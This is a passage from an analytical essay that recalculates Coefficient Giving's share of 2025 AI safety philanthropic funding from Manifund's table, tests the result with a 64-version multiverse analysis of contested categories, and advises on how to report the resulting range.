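Manifund says its table considers only grantmaking focused on AI safety for funders that work on several causes. Several rows don't meet that standard. The first row of the shares table compares Coefficient Giving's AI fund with everything SFF, Longview and Macroscopic gave, which understates Coefficient Giving's share.

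SFF is the easiest to correct. The Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended $34.33 million in 2025 and expected to distribute $34.92 million, since some early grants turned out larger than its final recommendations. Its grantees include Ovelle Bio, the Vitalism Charity Project and the Alliance to Feed the Earth in Disasters, none of which is mainly an AI safety organization. Replacing Manifund's $35 million with García's midpoint for AI, $29.4 million, changes the case with only the AI fund as follows:

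Other funders = $157.2 million − $35 million + $29.4 million = $151.6 million

Share = $324.3 million ÷ ($324.3 million + $151.6 million) = 68.1%

The share rises by only 0.7 points. García's lower bound would give 68.3% and the upper bound 68.0%, so it hardly matters which is right.

Longview's row could matter more, because it is the largest after Coefficient Giving's. Manifund takes the $60 million from a post by a Longview staff member, and notes that a later job posting gave a figure of more than $75 million but covered all of Longview's giving. The $60 million also covers everything the organization had directed, and Longview runs a nuclear weapons fund as well. Macroscopic's figure has a similar problem, since EA Forum's *Macroscopic Ventures* puts its 2025 grants at around $30 million without limiting that to AI, and Manifund notes that Macroscopic also donates to animal welfare.

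Neither organization breaks down these amounts by cause in what it publishes. If a quarter of each amount went to other causes, and SFF's row used its AI-only figure, the other funders' total would fall to $129.1 million. Coefficient Giving's share, counting only its AI fund, would then be 71.5%, four percentage points above the uncorrected figure.

Adding missing funders, by contrast, would lower Coefficient Giving's share. Manifund leaves the Future of Life Institute out of the table but reports that the institute made $7.08 million in grants in 2025. Manifund also leaves the 2025 entry for the Astralis Foundation blank, though Astralis said it had raised and deployed more than $30 million in its first 18 months. If $20 million of that went out in 2025, including both funders would reduce the combined share of Coefficient Giving's two funds from 72.3% to 69.0%.

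An error in the other funders' rows changes Coefficient Giving's share more than an equal error in its own rows. If its share is 72.3%, another $10 million from Coefficient Giving would raise the share by 0.5 percentage points, while another $10 million from any other funder would lower it by 1.3 points. Coefficient Giving's unpublished grants make it harder to calculate an accurate total, but someone who mostly cares about the share would do better to spend the time on Longview, Macroscopic and Astralis.

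Some rows may also overlap. The AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund made $1.75 million of its 2025 grants through Manifund's platform, so that money may be in both rows. Counting it only once raises the share by 0.2 points. Longview's row could also include money from Open Philanthropy, which lists a $15,961,273 general support grant to Longview from October 2024. If Longview had passed on all of it in 2025, its row would include $16.0 million that belongs under Coefficient Giving for 2024, and removing that would raise the share to 74.3%. The grant more likely paid for Longview's staff and offices, in which case there is no overlap.

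Each of these corrections leaves the share between 67% and 75%, but they don't reliably cancel out. The tables here give the share to a tenth of a percentage point so that readers can check the arithmetic, but the data are far less accurate than that.

### Why the share for 2026 may be much lower

Manifund's table also gives expected giving for 2026. Coefficient Giving is at $1 billion, and the other 12 funders add up to $852 million:

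| Funder | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|
| OpenAI Foundation | $250 million |
| Longview Philanthropy | $200 million |
| Macroscopic | $100 million |
| Astralis Foundation | $100 million |
| SFF | $64 million |
| Lightcone Commons | $45 million |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | $40 million |
| Schmidt Sciences | $20 million |
| BlueDot Impact | $11 million |
| GTR AI Safety Fund | $10 million |
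| Manifund | $8 million |
| Transformative AI Fund | $4 million |

On these figures, Coefficient Giving's share would be 54%, down from 72% in 2025, even though its own giving would more than double.

A fall in Coefficient Giving's share is plausible, but the size of this one depends mostly on targets and estimates. Longview's $200 million was a target on a hiring page that it has since removed. The OpenAI Foundation's $250 million is Manifund's estimate for a program that also covers biological defense and cybersecurity. If those two funders each gave half the AI safety funding projected in the table, Coefficient Giving's share would be 61%. Its own giving is also uneven. It committed $352 million to AI safety in August 2026 alone, slightly more than in all of 2025, so a count that stopped at the end of July would have given a very different result.

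The 2026 figures also make it harder to say who the largest funder is. Besides funding Coefficient Giving, Dustin Moskovitz is paying for $29.0 million of SFF's main round and was expected to put about $5 million into the first round of Lightcone Commons, a new platform where several donors fund grants together. Counting by original donor would add that $34 million to Moskovitz's total but subtract the part of Coefficient Giving's $1 billion that will come from other donors. If that part were 15%, as it was for the organization as a whole in 2024, Moskovitz and Tuna's share of the field would be about 48%, compared with 54% for Coefficient Giving.

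The organization's share measures how much of the field depends on one set of grantmakers, and the donors' share measures how much depends on one fortune. Anyone who publishes a figure should state which share it is.

### Running all 64 versions

The calculations so far change one or two rulings at a time. Six contested categories, each either included or excluded, give 2⁶ = 64 possible rules, and someone counting grants can calculate the result under each.

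Researchers in psychology and other fields call this a multiverse analysis. *Multicurious* (Short, Breznau and colleagues, 2026), a guide to the method, starts from the problem that researchers make many choices in processing data, often with several defensible options at each step, but a paper usually reports the result of only one combination. A multiverse analysis runs all the defensible combinations and reports all the results. The guide recommends that researchers write down the options, and how they chose them, before seeing any results. This is good advice for funding counts too, because someone who has already seen the shares may be tempted to reject inconvenient rulings as unreasonable.

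The calculation itself is short. If F₀ and T₀ are the largest funder's grants and the total when every contested category is out, and x is 1 for a category that is in and 0 for one that is out, then:

Share = (F₀ + x₁a₁ + … + x₆a₆) ÷ (T₀ + x₁(a₁ + b₁) + … + x₆(a₆ + b₆))

A spreadsheet needs 64 rows, one for each pattern of zeros and ones, and seven pairs of amounts. The counter gets those amounts by giving every grant one code, either "uncontested" or one of the six categories, and adding up the money by code and funder. A grant that fits two categories, such as a policy fellowship, must go in only one, or the formula will count it twice.

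Manifund's Trace database is a convenient place to start, but its cause tags don't match the six categories, so someone would have to recode the AI safety grants. Its lump estimates for funders that don't report need a separate line in the totals.

Nobody has published such a recoding for 2025, so the example below (in millions of dollars) mixes real figures with guesses. It shows how the method works and should not replace a real count.

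| Category | Coefficient Giving | Others | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncontested | 239 | 101 | What is left of the AI fund and the other funders' rows |
| Existential-risk centers | 5 | 2 | Guess; SFF's grantees with two causes |
| Training and community building | 85 | 5 | The whole GCR fund; guess |
| AI governance | 60 | 40 | Guesses |
| Biosecurity | 65 | 10 | Coefficient Giving's figure; guess |
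| AI ethics | 0 | 100 | One-fifth of Humanity AI's pledge |
| Research that may advance capabilities | 20 | 5 | Guesses |

The recalculation subtracts the amounts for centers, governance and capabilities from Coefficient Giving's $324 million AI fund. The other funders' rows start at $153 million, using García's upper bound for SFF. The $5 million for training and community building is partly based on SFF's list, which includes $2.9 million in five grants to Lightcone, PIBBSS, MATS, AI Safety Camp and the Centre for Effective Altruism.

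Across the 64 versions, the total ranges from $340 million to $737 million. Coefficient Giving's share is lowest, at 54%, when AI ethics is the only contested category counted. It is highest, at 77%, when training, biosecurity and capabilities research are counted and the other three contested categories are not.

To find which ruling matters most, the counter pairs each of the 32 versions that include a category with the version that differs only in leaving it out. The average difference across the 32 pairs is the ruling's typical effect.

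| Category added | Average change in share | Range of changes |
|---|---|---|
| AI ethics | −12.6 points | −16.0 to −10.1 |
| Training and community building | +4.7 points | +3.3 to +6.8 |
| Biosecurity | +2.8 points | +1.6 to +4.7 |
| AI governance | −1.3 points | −2.9 to +1.1 |
| Research that may advance capabilities | +0.6 points | +0.1 to +1.4 |
| Existential-risk centers | +0.1 points | −0.1 to +0.3 |

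Including AI ethics changes Coefficient Giving's share by far the most, because it adds $100 million, none of it from Coefficient Giving. Governance also adds $100 million but barely changes the share, because Coefficient Giving provides 60% of that money, which isn't far from its share of everything else. Adding governance lowers the share in all the versions without ethics, where the share starts at 70% or more, and raises it in some of the versions with ethics, where the share can start below 60%. Someone who tested governance against only one baseline would miss this change in direction.

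These rankings depend on the inputs. If ethics funders gave only $18 million in 2025, the total of Humanity AI's named grants so far, then adding ethics to a total that already includes everything except biosecurity would lower the share by 2.3 points instead of 11. Training and community building would then matter more. The counter should therefore rerun the 64 versions with a low and a high value for every guess, starting with the one for ethics.

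### Which versions belong in the range

Some of the 64 versions are hard to defend. Short and colleagues recommend judging whole combinations as well as individual choices, because two options that are each reasonable may not make sense together. For example, it is hard to justify a rule that counts respirators or audits of hiring software as AI safety but excludes policy work on AI. Dropping the 24 versions that count biosecurity or ethics but not governance leaves 40, with shares from 55% to 76%. The range barely changes, so there is little point in this example in arguing over which combinations are too strange to include.

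Short and colleagues also separate defensible options from equivalent ones, meaning interchangeable ways of answering the same question, and this distinction matters more here. Counting a training program in full and counting it at half weight are both attempts to measure the same thing. But a total that includes ethics grants measures funding to reduce harm from AI in general, while a total that excludes them measures funding to reduce catastrophic risks. Both totals are reasonable, but their average would not answer either question.

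Coefficient Giving's share also divides according to whether ethics is included. It is between 68% and 77% in the 32 versions without ethics, and between 54% and 65% in the 32 with it. The two ranges don't overlap, so giving a single range of 54% to 77% would hide the analysis's most useful finding.

A specification curve, a chart that orders all the versions from the lowest result to the highest, makes this kind of gap easy to see. A grid of marks underneath shows which rulings each version uses. Here the line would rise gradually to 65%, jump to 68% and continue to 77%, and the marks for ethics would stop at the jump.

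The 64 results are not a probability distribution. Coefficient Giving's share is above half in all of them, but that doesn't make it certain that the true share is above half. In the version where its share is lowest, Coefficient Giving gave $239 million and the others gave $201 million. If ethics funders had given $138 million instead of $100 million, its share in that version would be exactly half. The number of versions above or below a given share also depends on how the counter divides the categories. Splitting governance into domestic and international policy would double the number of versions without adding information about the money.

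Allowing a weight of one half as a third option for each category would give 3⁶ = 729 versions, but it wouldn't widen the range. As a category's weight increases from 0 to 1, the share moves in only one direction, so the highest and lowest shares always occur at a weight of 0 or 1. The 64 versions are enough to find the range, and partial weights are mainly useful for the middle figure.

### Reporting the result

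A reader needs a main figure as well as a range. The main figure should come from the codebook's own rulings, chosen in advance, not from the middle of the range. In the example, the closest simple version counts centers, training, governance and capabilities research, and leaves out biosecurity. It is a little too generous, because it includes the whole GCR fund, and a real count would take out general effective altruism grants. The results could then go in a table like this:

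| Result for 2025 (illustrative) | Catastrophic risks only | AI ethics included |
|---|---|---|
| Total, main rulings | $562 million | $662 million |
| Total, all 32 versions | $340–637 million | $440–737 million |
| Largest funder's share, main rulings | 73% | 62% |
| Largest funder's share, all 32 versions | 68–77% | 54–65% |
| Ruling with the largest effect on the share | Training and community building | Training and community building |

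The notes under the table should give the date of the data, the version of the codebook, whether amounts are awards or payments, and how much money the counter couldn't classify. They should also identify the inputs that are estimates, which here would include Longview's $60 million, the $15 million for the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund and the whole amount for ethics. Publishing the seven pairs of amounts lets readers who disagree with a ruling find their own version without repeating the work.

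The text around the table should include only claims that the range supports. "Coefficient Giving provides 73% of AI safety funding" is too precise, because a reader could reverse one reasonable ruling and get 69% (by leaving out training) or 76% (by leaving out governance). It also omits the year and the definition of AI safety. "Most AI safety funding comes from one organization" is true in all 64 versions, but in some of them the share is barely over half, and the claim could stop being true in 2026.

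This claim fits both the example and the simpler calculations from Manifund's table: "In 2025, Coefficient Giving provided roughly two-thirds to three-quarters of recorded philanthropic funding to reduce catastrophic risks from AI. If AI ethics work also counts and received about $100 million, the share was probably between 54% and 65%."
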